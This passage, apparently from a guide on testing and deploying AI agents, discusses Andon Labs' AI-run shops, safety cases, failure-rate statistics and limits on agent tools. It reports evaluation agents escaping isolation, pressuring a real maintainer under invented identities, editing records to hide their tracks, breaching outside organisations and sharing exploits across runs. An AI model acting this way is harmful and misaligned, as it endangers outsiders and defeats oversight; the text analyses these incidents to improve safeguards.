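The agent posted the job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire, but Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. The company added "For now" to its promise, quoted in Fortune (2026), that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

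The agent then failed to schedule any staff for opening day, SFist reports. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions further scheduling problems and large orders the shop didn't need. The agent predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

Andon Labs had similar trouble with another agent, Mona, which it put in charge of a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A simulation might have tracked the eggs only as stock, which would have made the order look reasonable.

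In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee, the first such case the company knew of. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it while one employee kept arriving late. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna first suggested a formal warning and then recommended dismissal, as Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* recounts, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna had gone months without recommending dismissal until someone pointed it to the policy. Lukas Petersson, the other founder, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

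By then, the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, a loss of $38,800. Petersson blamed the agent's lenient management. If the rent also comes out of this balance, four months' rent of $30,000 would explain most of the loss. Early on, the agent had calculated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses.

*On Running a Real Business*, an account of the trial published on Andon Market's website in the agent's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. These include orders for tinned seafood and changes to staff schedules. The claim may well be true, but outsiders would need the logs to be confident, because the earlier shopkeeper recorded a meeting that never took place.

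### How much one shop can show

Andon Market lost money, but so do many new shops with human managers. To find out how much of the loss was the agent's fault, Andon Labs would have needed several similar shops, some run by people. The publicity also makes the figures harder to interpret, because some customers presumably came to see the AI shop rather than to buy anything.

Several trials showing the same weakness are better evidence than one shop's accounts. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs says that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff. One customer asked an agent to include a "trust score" in its messages, and the agent seemed to pay more attention to the score than to making money. The office shop and Andon Market had the same problem with newer models. These two cases aren't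 independent, though, because both used Claude models and involved Andon Labs.

Staff who step in also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose the shop's general agent handles 200 real complaints and makes two costly mistakes, and the manager stops it just before six more. If she reports only the two, the failure rate is 1 percent, but without her it would have been 4 percent. She should record what the agent was about to do each time she stops it and count that as a failure.

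A live trial can have a control group. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes a field experiment in which researchers randomly varied what they told 4,562 jobseekers about how a service would match them with employers. When the researchers disclosed that AI did the matching, participation was about a quarter lower than when they said people did it or gave no source. Because the disclosure was randomly assigned, it very likely caused the difference. The manager could run a small version by tossing a coin to decide whether the general agent or a member of staff handles each complaint. After a few hundred complaints she could compare refunds, repeat complaints and unplanned purchases, though rare disasters would probably still not show up.

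### AISI's agents and a real software maintainer

Some agents have dealt with real people during tests that weren't meant to be trials on the public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets models challenges on simulated computer networks to measure how well they could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it ran one challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. Companies don't normally offer the models to the public in this form.

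In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the contribution in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and followed those instructions.

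On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it, as AISI had no system for watching the evaluation while it ran. AISI found that the behaviour caused no real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

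Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to solve the challenge, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made this seem impossible within the rules. But some agents went beyond the rules even when they had correct instructions. AISI also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need such instructions.

The runs don't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused what others had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI also can't tell when the agent understood that the people were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. The public account comes mainly from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American. AISI says it plans to have METR, an independent group that evaluates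 AI models, review the incident.

AISI is now building finer controls on what its agents can access, adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checking that every task has a legitimate solution. It is also auditing past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

### The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three cases

Unlike AISI, which had chosen to connect its agents to the internet, OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in its internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks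 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also accessed other third-party environments.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the affected credentials and discovered that they had already been revoked. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and brought in outside advisers to check its understanding of what the models had done.

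The behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week covers the attack but leaves out the earlier weeks, in which an outside reviewer might have asked why nobody responded.

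METR's August 2026 report describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on a real company. METR thought the main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. If so, the agents attacked for much the same reason that Malmqvist's models proposed editing the game files in tic-tac-toe.

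The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes stronger limits on network access, regular security tests, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, changes to training and a central team for responding to incidents. OpenAI also claims that its product safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That is somewhat reassuring for customers, but it also means that OpenAI wasn't relying on a relevant safeguard it already had where its most capable models were working.

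Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, and malicious software from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic's search of old transcripts missed another incident. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

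### The edge of a test is an assumption

All three organisations had assumed, at least implicitly, that they knew what their agents could do during a test, and all three were wrong. AISI granted internet access so that agents could download tools, but the same connection let them take indirect actions, such as opening accounts and writing to strangers. OpenAI assumed its controls blocked all internet access, and they didn't. Anthropic's settings differed from what its evaluations required.

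An assessor should therefore treat the barrier between a test and the outside world like any other obstacle on her list, and record the evidence that it holds. She can try to open an outside website from the test machine, then ask someone with more technical skill to try harder. Even if both fail, a more capable agent might succeed, so she also needs an alarm outside the machine that goes off when anything unexpected leaves it.

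She should also check whether runs are separate. AISI's agents found one another's accounts, and OpenAI's agents exchanged messages. If the shop tests ten copies of its agent at once and they share an inbox, a trick that one copy discovers is available to the other nine.

The manager could have this problem even when she isn't testing cyberattacks. Suppose she builds her fake supplier website on an ordinary laptop, and its checkout breaks. The agent still has a browser, so it might go to the real supplier's website, where the shop is already logged in, and order the kettle there. The supplier would then deliver a real kettle, although she thought the order was simulated.

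### Before a live trial starts

Suppose the manager wants the general agent to handle 200 real complaints over a month. She should first list the groups of people it could affect, including people who have never heard of the shop. She needs a decision for each group before the agent starts.

| Who could be affected | What might happen to them | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in the trial | Wrong advice about a faulty kettle | Tell them about the agent; let them choose a person instead |
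| Other customers | Publication of their addresses | Keep their records off the agent's computer |
| The supplier | Orders that the shop later disputes | Tell it about the trial and the largest order it should accept |
| Freelancers and job applicants | Wasted time or unpaid work | Tell them an agent is hiring; have a person guarantee their pay |
| Strangers | Unwanted or deceptive messages | Have a person approve any new recipient |

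The manager can easily get consent from some of these people but has no way to ask others. Anthropic's employees knew that an AI agent ran their office shop, and many enjoyed fooling it. The software maintainer in AISI's case hadn't agreed to take part, and AISI couldn't have asked beforehand because it didn't know whom the agent would contact. If the manager can't ask someone's permission, she has to prevent contact or have a very good reason to allow it.

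Telling jobseekers about an AI manager might drive away about a quarter of applicants if they react as people did to AI matching in the Stanford experiment. Those who remain may be unusually relaxed about AI. The drop in participation suggests that many people care about this information, which is a strong reason to give it to them even if keeping quiet would produce a more typical group. The manager can report that her results come from people who agreed to deal with an agent.

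She should then ask the shop's insurer, in writing, whether its policy covers losses caused by an AI agent. She should ask specifically about promises the agent makes, injuries that follow from its advice and leaks of customers' data, since a policy might cover one and exclude another. If the insurer says no or doesn't answer clearly, the shop needs enough money set aside to compensate people itself. If it can't afford that, it should run a smaller trial.

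Finally, she needs rules for stopping, with a named person who can stop the trial without asking anyone. She can estimate how much might go wrong before that happens. If the agent takes $r$ actions an hour, somebody notices a problem after $d$ hours, and stopping the agent takes another $s$ hours, the number of actions in between is

$$N = r(d+s).$$

An agent that sends 40 emails an hour can send 1,000 before being stopped if the manager reads its log once a day and needs an hour to shut it down. Halving the shutdown time would prevent only 20 of them. Detection also took much longer than shutdown at AISI, which stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started about three days earlier. An automatic pause after 20 emails would protect the shop much more than a faster off switch.

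Some rules should end the trial after a single event, such as a message sent under a false name, an attempt to get round a limit or an injury, however well the other 199 complaints went. The manager should write these rules down in advance, because after three weeks of good results it would be easy to decide that one odd email didn't count.

Stopping the agent also leaves its commitments in place. The tracking subscription still has 23 months to run, a freelancer expects to be paid on Friday, and a scheduled program may still be emailing customers. AISI had to work with GitHub, the code-sharing site its agents had used, to remove what the agents left behind and notify the people they had contacted. The manager should budget for the cleanup and keep the agent's log until the cleanup is finished.

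### Whether to run live trials at all

Andon Labs' founders argue that businesses will use agents this way regardless. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, they say, "we'd rather be the ones running it first while monitoring every interaction". They have a point, because a company that studies its agent and publishes the mistakes gives other businesses a chance to avoid them. $38,800 is a modest price if it keeps many shops from trusting an agent too early.

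The argument doesn't justify every trial, though. Other companies may go ahead without waiting for the results, and a company that runs a trial also gets publicity from it. Andon Labs can reasonably risk its own money and lease, but its employees and customers bear some of the risk too, which is why the guaranteed wages and the human review of the dismissal matter.

AISI has a different defence. It tests models before the public can use them, and a human attacker would have the internet, so a test without it might underestimate what a model can do. AISI also discovered that an agent would deceive strangers to finish a task, and it would be better to learn this from an institute that publishes its findings than from a criminal. But the test exposed the maintainer to an attack. AISI says it used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could probably have let the agents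 download their tools without letting them write to strangers.

A live trial seems justified when the people who might be harmed have agreed to it, the organisation running it can pay for the likely losses, and a simulation couldn't answer the question. The shop could meet those conditions in a month-long trial of an agent handling kettle complaints, perhaps starting with its own staff as customers. Andon Labs came reasonably close to meeting them with its store. AISI's evaluation didn't meet the consent condition, which would be hard to meet in any test of attack skills on the open internet.

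## Turning test results into a judgement of risk

After the simulations and the live trial, the manager has logs, failure counts and a list of things she couldn't test. She has to decide whether the shop should use the general agent. Engineers in dangerous industries justify this kind of decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies.

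### Cannot, would not, or would be stopped

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a robber and a diamond to explain the possible arguments that an AI system is safe. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't steal it, is someone who doesn't steal, or is in jail. The corresponding arguments for AI systems are called inability, trustworthiness and control. The paper adds a fourth, deference, in which people might one day rely on a credible AI adviser to vouch for other systems.

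Clymer and colleagues accept an inability argument only if the model would be harmless with every restriction removed. They would classify the refund agent's $50 limit as control, because the same model could do more with better tools. Judging the model and its tools together is more useful for the shop, since the model can't refund anybody without them. The table applies the three grounds to the model and tools together.

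| Harm | Refund agent | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out $5,000 at once | Cannot: the tool stops at $50 | Would be stopped by the card limit, if it pays by card |
| Signs a 24-month contract | Cannot: no tool for it | Would not, as far as the tests show |
| Publishes a customer's address | Cannot: it sends only templates | Would not, as far as the tests show |
| Closes a complaint about an electric shock | Would be stopped by the filter for words like "shock" | Would be stopped by the same filter, if the manager keeps it |

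Most of the refund agent's safety case rests on what it can't do. Once the manager gives it a browser and a card, she has to rely on the model's disposition or on something that would stop it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts a similar shift as models become more capable, and warns that methods for arguing safety on grounds other than inability were not yet well established. The shop's agent loses the inability argument because it has more tools, even though the model is no more capable than before.

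Good behaviour with few tools is also weak evidence about behaviour with many. A model that has handled 10,000 refunds honestly without access to a payment card has had no chance to misuse one. Clymer and colleagues include a move from "few options" to "more options" among the changes that can make a model behave differently after release. They compare this to people, who now have access to drugs their ancestors never had to resist.

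### What 1,000 clean runs prove

Suppose the manager simulates the kettle order 1,000 times and the agent never overspends. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To get a 95 percent upper bound, she finds the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

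| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the clean runs alone can't show that. Three million runs would cost $216 million at $72 each, the cost per task for Claude Opus 4.8 on *OSWorld 2.0*.

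Only runs in which the agent could have failed count towards $n$. If it reached a working checkout in 30 of 100 runs, the bound is about 10 percent, not 3 percent. The count restarts whenever the manager changes the agent. If it overspends on run 600 and she rewrites its instructions, the earlier runs no longer count because they tested a different agent.

When some runs do fail, she can calculate a range. With $\hat p$ as the observed failure rate and $z = 1.96$, a common formula (the Wilson interval) gives the 95 percent range as

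$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

In the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is an observed rate of 8.2 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 4.5 to 14.4 percent. Five of the models took no such actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, so their average rate could still be as high as 6.6 percent.

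These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the tests resemble real use. Neither was true of the institute's runs, so the range should be wider. The results also don't show that agents break the rules in 8 percent of office jobs.

The shop's tests could also differ from real use in more ordinary ways. If every simulated customer is polite and writes in English, 1,000 clean runs are weak evidence of how the agent would handle an angry customer writing in Spanish. More runs of the same test would lower the calculated bound, but they would still leave out such customers. The manager would learn more from testing 1,000 varied complaints than from repeating one complaint 1,000 times. She should also repeat some of them, because a model can respond differently to the same message.

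### Failures too rare to see in tests

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a test can miss when it tries each request only once. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models that developers had trained to be safe. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent. The shop's agent probably uses a much better model, so these rates don't apply to it, but it could still mishandle a complaint that it handled well once.

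Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such low probabilities to forecast failures that haven't happened yet:

1. Take a sample of requests, say 1,000, and estimate the probability $p$ that each one produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of how many requests it would take, on average, to find one that high.
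4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of requests expected in real use.

The method relies on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as rare floods. If the probabilities follow a certain common kind of distribution, the highest score among $n$ requests grows roughly linearly with $\log n$.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72 percent were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

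Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Those choices are closer to what an agent does, but the model made them when answering artificial multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that the model might act differently in an open-ended situation.

Their forecasts assume that the test requests and the real ones come from the same population, and that the test set is large enough for its highest scores to follow the line. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the model, or forecast beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test set. For the shop's general agent, the first assumption is harder to accept. A new supplier login or a redesigned website could change what the agent encounters, and the line gives no information about kinds of cases that weren't in the sample.

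Estimating such small probabilities normally takes a huge number of samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect those answers, and correct for the alteration. If the altered copy gives a particular answer 100 times as often as the original, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates.

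The developer could do this, but the manager can't, because it requires access to the model's internal parameters. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, so the method still needs testing on agents that work through a long task.

They also found that ordinary rewording can change the risk enormously. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the estimate was 28 percent for the worst of 25 rewordings. The manager should therefore write each test complaint in several ways, especially when a customer is asking for money.

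### Grading harms that aren't on any list

A failure rate doesn't tell the manager how bad the failures are. She can't score every possible harm in advance, as she could for the refund agent, but she can prepare questions to ask about any act the agent might attempt. These thresholds are invented for a small shop:

| Question about one act | Minor | Serious | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would it take to put right? | An apology or a small payment | Days of work or a large payment | Nothing would fully put it right |
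| How much could the shop owe? | Under $500 | $500 to $20,000 | Over $20,000, or no stated limit |
| How many people does it affect? | One or two | Up to 50 | More than 50 |

She takes the worst of the three answers as the grade, because an average could hide a severe one. An undeserved $40 refund is minor, and the $960 tracking subscription is serious. Publishing several hundred addresses costs almost nothing on the day, but it is severe because people may already have copied them. Wrong advice that leaves a customer burned is also severe, although it affects only one person.

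The questions can be answered even for acts that nobody foresaw. Suppose the agent signs the shop up as a collection point for another company's parcels. The manager has never considered this, but she can find out how to cancel, what the shop owes if a parcel disappears, and how many people will turn up on Monday.

She then has to consider how many times the act could happen before anyone intervenes. An email promising one customer a free $40 kettle is minor, but a fast agent could send 300 of them in a morning. That would be severe, because it would affect 300 people and cost up to $12,000.

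Copies of the same model create a similar problem across businesses. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad order on any day. If their faults are independent, about ten shops have trouble on a typical day. If they share one fault that a particular web page triggers, nothing may happen for years, and then all 10,000 could place a bad order on the same day. The average is still ten a day, but a supplier that can handle ten returns may not survive 10,000. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists running many copies in parallel among the advantages that could make advanced AI dangerous. Copies that make the same mistake are a reason to raise the grade even if they have no superhuman ability.

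### How much testing is enough

Clymer and colleagues reproduce a risk matrix used in the aviation industry, a grid that sets a lower acceptable probability for more severe outcomes. The manager can set limits for the general agent in the same way. If it handles 200 complaints a month, she might accept a minor failure in 1 case in 100, or about two a month. She might accept a serious failure in 1 case in 10,000, or about one every four years, and a severe failure in 1 case in a million.

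By the $3/n$ rule, the manager needs 300 clean runs to support the limit for minor failures, 30,000 for serious ones and three million for severe ones. The shop could manage 300. Testing the model's disposition can therefore justify letting it risk a minor harm, but not a severe one. For severe harms, she has to make the harm impossible or show that something other than the model's disposition would stop it.

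A separate check reduces the amount of testing a great deal. If 3,000 clean runs show that the agent attempts a severe act in at most 1 case in 1,000, and the check stops all 3,000 bad attempts that testers stage, then the chance that an attempt gets through is at most about

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

That takes 6,000 tests instead of three million, though combining two 95 percent bounds guarantees only about 90 percent confidence. The method also requires the agent and the check to fail independently. If both use the same model, a supplier's misleading web page might cause both to fail, so the check would add little. Clymer and colleagues expect most of the danger to come from such correlated failures, and suggest training the checking model on different data. A plain software rule that rejects any contract longer than a month would be even more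 independent.

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers rely too heavily on tests. People trust aircraft because engineers reduced the chance of harm at every stage of design, not just because the test planes didn't crash. In their field, engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce what they can't eliminate, and record who accepts the remaining risk. British regulators expect that risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner keeps reducing it until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. By this standard, the manager should take easy precautions even if the tests find no problems. For example, if the agent never needs to sign contracts, she should block it from signing them if that would take her only an afternoon.

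Another weakness of safety cases is that the person writing one usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues recommend having outside experts write an opposing "risk case" that argues the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history doesn't show that an opposing argument is useless. The manager could at least ask a sceptical colleague to write a page on how the agent might ruin the shop, and answer it before she signs anything.

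She should also write down what would invalidate her conclusion. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) says that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system, and recommends that a safety case for agents track delegated authority, changed assumptions and remaining unknowns. If a change requires the manager to revisit her list of actions, she should also revisit this decision.

### Developers' thresholds for dangerous skills

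The companies that make the models face a similar decision before the manager ever sees one. Many have frontier safety policies, rules for keeping the risks of their most advanced models acceptable, an idea that METR introduced in 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests models for dangerous skills in three domains, each with two thresholds:

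| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful weaknesses | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
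| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and in September it named Astra its first model at that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them.

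The determination about Astra was useful to anyone worried about cyberattacks, but it doesn't help the manager estimate how often the model would order 500 kettles, because that depends mostly on the model's disposition and the shop's tools.

### Do purchases and contracts fall under a threshold?

The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The entry closest to the shop's problem is "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", which includes acquiring resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI lists this only as a research category, which means it is still studying the risk and hasn't set a threshold.

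OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company published to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU, sets a lower bar. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its four categories match those in the EU's code of practice. One of them, loss of control, includes evading a user's controls, as well as acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them.

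An agent that steals from a supplier could fall under loss of control if the loss were large enough. One that splits a declined $2,000 order into four might be evading its user's controls. But none of the categories is about lawful purchases or contracts, however unwise. An order of 500 kettles at $18 each also costs only $9,000, so more than 111,000 shops would have to make the same mistake to lose $1 billion, and someone would have to decide whether those losses counted as a single incident.

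Developers have good reasons to concentrate on a few domains. OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm, measure the relevant skill, and show that the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An order for too many kettles fails most of these tests. People made such mistakes long before AI, and the shop can often return or resell the extra kettles. A company that tried to set a threshold for every bad purchase might also pay less attention to biological weapons. OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms.

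An agent may not need a dangerous skill if it can hire someone who has it. A model that fails a laboratory test might still hire a chemist, who might not know what the work was for. An assessor who looks only at the model's own knowledge of chemistry could miss this possibility. Clymer and colleagues recognise that ordinary acts can be steps towards a catastrophe. One of their example tests for whether AI systems could acquire destructive power is whether they can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks.

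Feakins and colleagues ask who decides when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard, and whether that point comes when it might cost billions, when someone might foreseeably die, or only when a superintelligent system is scheming. The same fault in a model might lead to one bad order at a kettle shop and a much worse decision at a hospital, so evaluators who base the threshold on the size of the final harm may find the fault very late.

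Assessing the whole action set deals with both problems, but it has to be repeated for each set of tools, because the action set depends on them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that applying the same standards to very different agents would create needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps for others. Bengio and colleagues suggest reducing the scope of an agent's actions as one way to limit its impact. The shop can do this however skilled the model is.

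It seems reasonable for developers to keep their thresholds for extreme harms and for businesses to assess the actions they make available to agents. But these measures can miss moderate harms that many businesses suffer at once. For example, 50,000 managers might each see one bad order of kettles and send it back. Only the developer, or perhaps a large supplier, could notice that the orders share the same fault. Developers could address these harms by estimating the total loss across all their customers, and by publishing how often their agents make purchases or sign contracts that nobody approved.

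## Limiting an agent's actions and watching it after release

The shop's manager can't retrain the model, but she decides what tools, logins and money the agent gets. She can take some of these away, restrict others and check how it uses the rest. Each restriction makes the agent less useful, and some work only while a busy person keeps watching.

### Six limits, from strongest to weakest

Removing a tool is the strongest limit because it works no matter what the model decides. Without a command line, the general agent can't write a program that emails 300 customers, but it also can't run a useful script, such as one that finds everyone who bought a kettle from the same faulty batch. Removal fails when another tool can do the same job. Some websites run any code a visitor types in, so an agent that loses its command line but keeps an unrestricted browser can still run programs.

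Read-only access lets the agent look at orders and past complaints without changing them. This protects the shop's records from damage, but staff have to make every correction themselves. Read-only access doesn't keep the records private, because the agent can copy what it reads into an email or a web form. Reading can also have side effects, since opening a link may confirm a subscription and a search sends the search terms to whoever runs the website.

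A list of allowed sites or payees limits whom the agent can deal with. If the list contains only the supplier and one courier, the agent can't sign up for a parcel-tracking service, post on a help forum or find a cheaper courier. Somebody also has to update the list whenever the shop changes suppliers. These lists fail when an entry covers more than it seems to. If the manager approves a large online marketplace as a payee, the agent can pay any seller on it, and if she approves a webmail site, the agent can write to anyone.

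A cumulative spending cap stops the agent from splitting one large purchase into several small ones, but a cap of $2,000 a day still allows $60,000 in a 30-day month. The manager would do better with a prepaid account that she tops up once a month, plus a lower credit limit with the supplier for orders on invoice. But a faulty batch might bring in 80 complaints in a week, and a $2,000 account would run out after 50 refunds of $40.

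Requiring human approval for irreversible actions is more flexible, because a person can judge an action that nobody thought to list. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. An approval step would very likely have prevented this, since few people would approve that ticket by mistake.

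Most bad requests look ordinary, so a manager can easily miss them. Suppose a general agent asks her for approval 60 times a day and makes one bad request every two weeks. She will have approved more than 800 good requests before the bad one arrives, and she may be clicking "yes" while talking on the phone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call this rubber-stamping. They worry that a misaligned agent could exploit it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They add that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are important enough to need approval, so it is safer for ordinary software to decide which requests go to the manager. A colleague could test her by slipping in a few bad requests each month, such as an order for 500 kettles, and counting how many she approves.

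A maximum number of steps is the weakest of the six. It stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, and someone has to review the work before the agent continues. But ordering 500 kettles takes no more steps than ordering one, and a single command can start a program that runs all night. The limit also cuts off long jobs that are going well. If the software doesn't keep count across sessions, the agent gets the full number of steps again every time it restarts.

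One unrestricted tool can let an agent bypass most of these limits. The manager might make the customer records read-only, cap spending on the card and require approval for emails, but leave the agent an unrestricted browser signed in to the shop's accounts. The agent could then use websites to edit orders, pay with a saved card and write to customers.

### The general agent with every limit applied

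Suppose the manager avoids that mistake and applies all six limits. She removes the command line, makes the customer records read-only and restricts the browser to the supplier's and the courier's websites. She replaces the card with a prepaid account that she tops up with $2,000 a month. The agent can email only customers with open complaints, a colleague has to approve any order above $200, and every session ends after 100 steps.

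The fixed-action method still doesn't work, because she can't state the worst effect of every action the agent can take. The table shows what each remaining tool lets the agent do and what she could do about it.

| What the agent still has | What it could still do | Change that would bound it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid account | Lose $2,000 a month | None needed |
| Supplier's website | Place many orders of just under $200 on the shop's invoice | A tool that orders one replacement per complaint |
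| Courier's website | Send a driver to any address the courier serves | A tool that collects only from the address on the order |
| Email to customers | Promise anything, or give dangerous advice | Templates |
| Read-only customer records | Pass one customer's details to another | Access only to the record for the current complaint |

If she makes the changes in the last column, the method works. But the agent is then a narrow one, with only the refund agent's four tools plus one for ordering replacements and one for booking collections. This is probably unavoidable, because a tool that can deal with unforeseen complaints can also do other things nobody foresaw.

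The shop may not lose much by the change. Suppose 170 of the 200 complaints logged in the manager's month-long trial needed only a refund, a replacement or a collection. The six-tool agent can handle those by itself. The general agent can work on the other 30, with somebody approving each message and order. Thirty cases a month are few enough for that person to read properly.

### Should developers build narrow systems instead?

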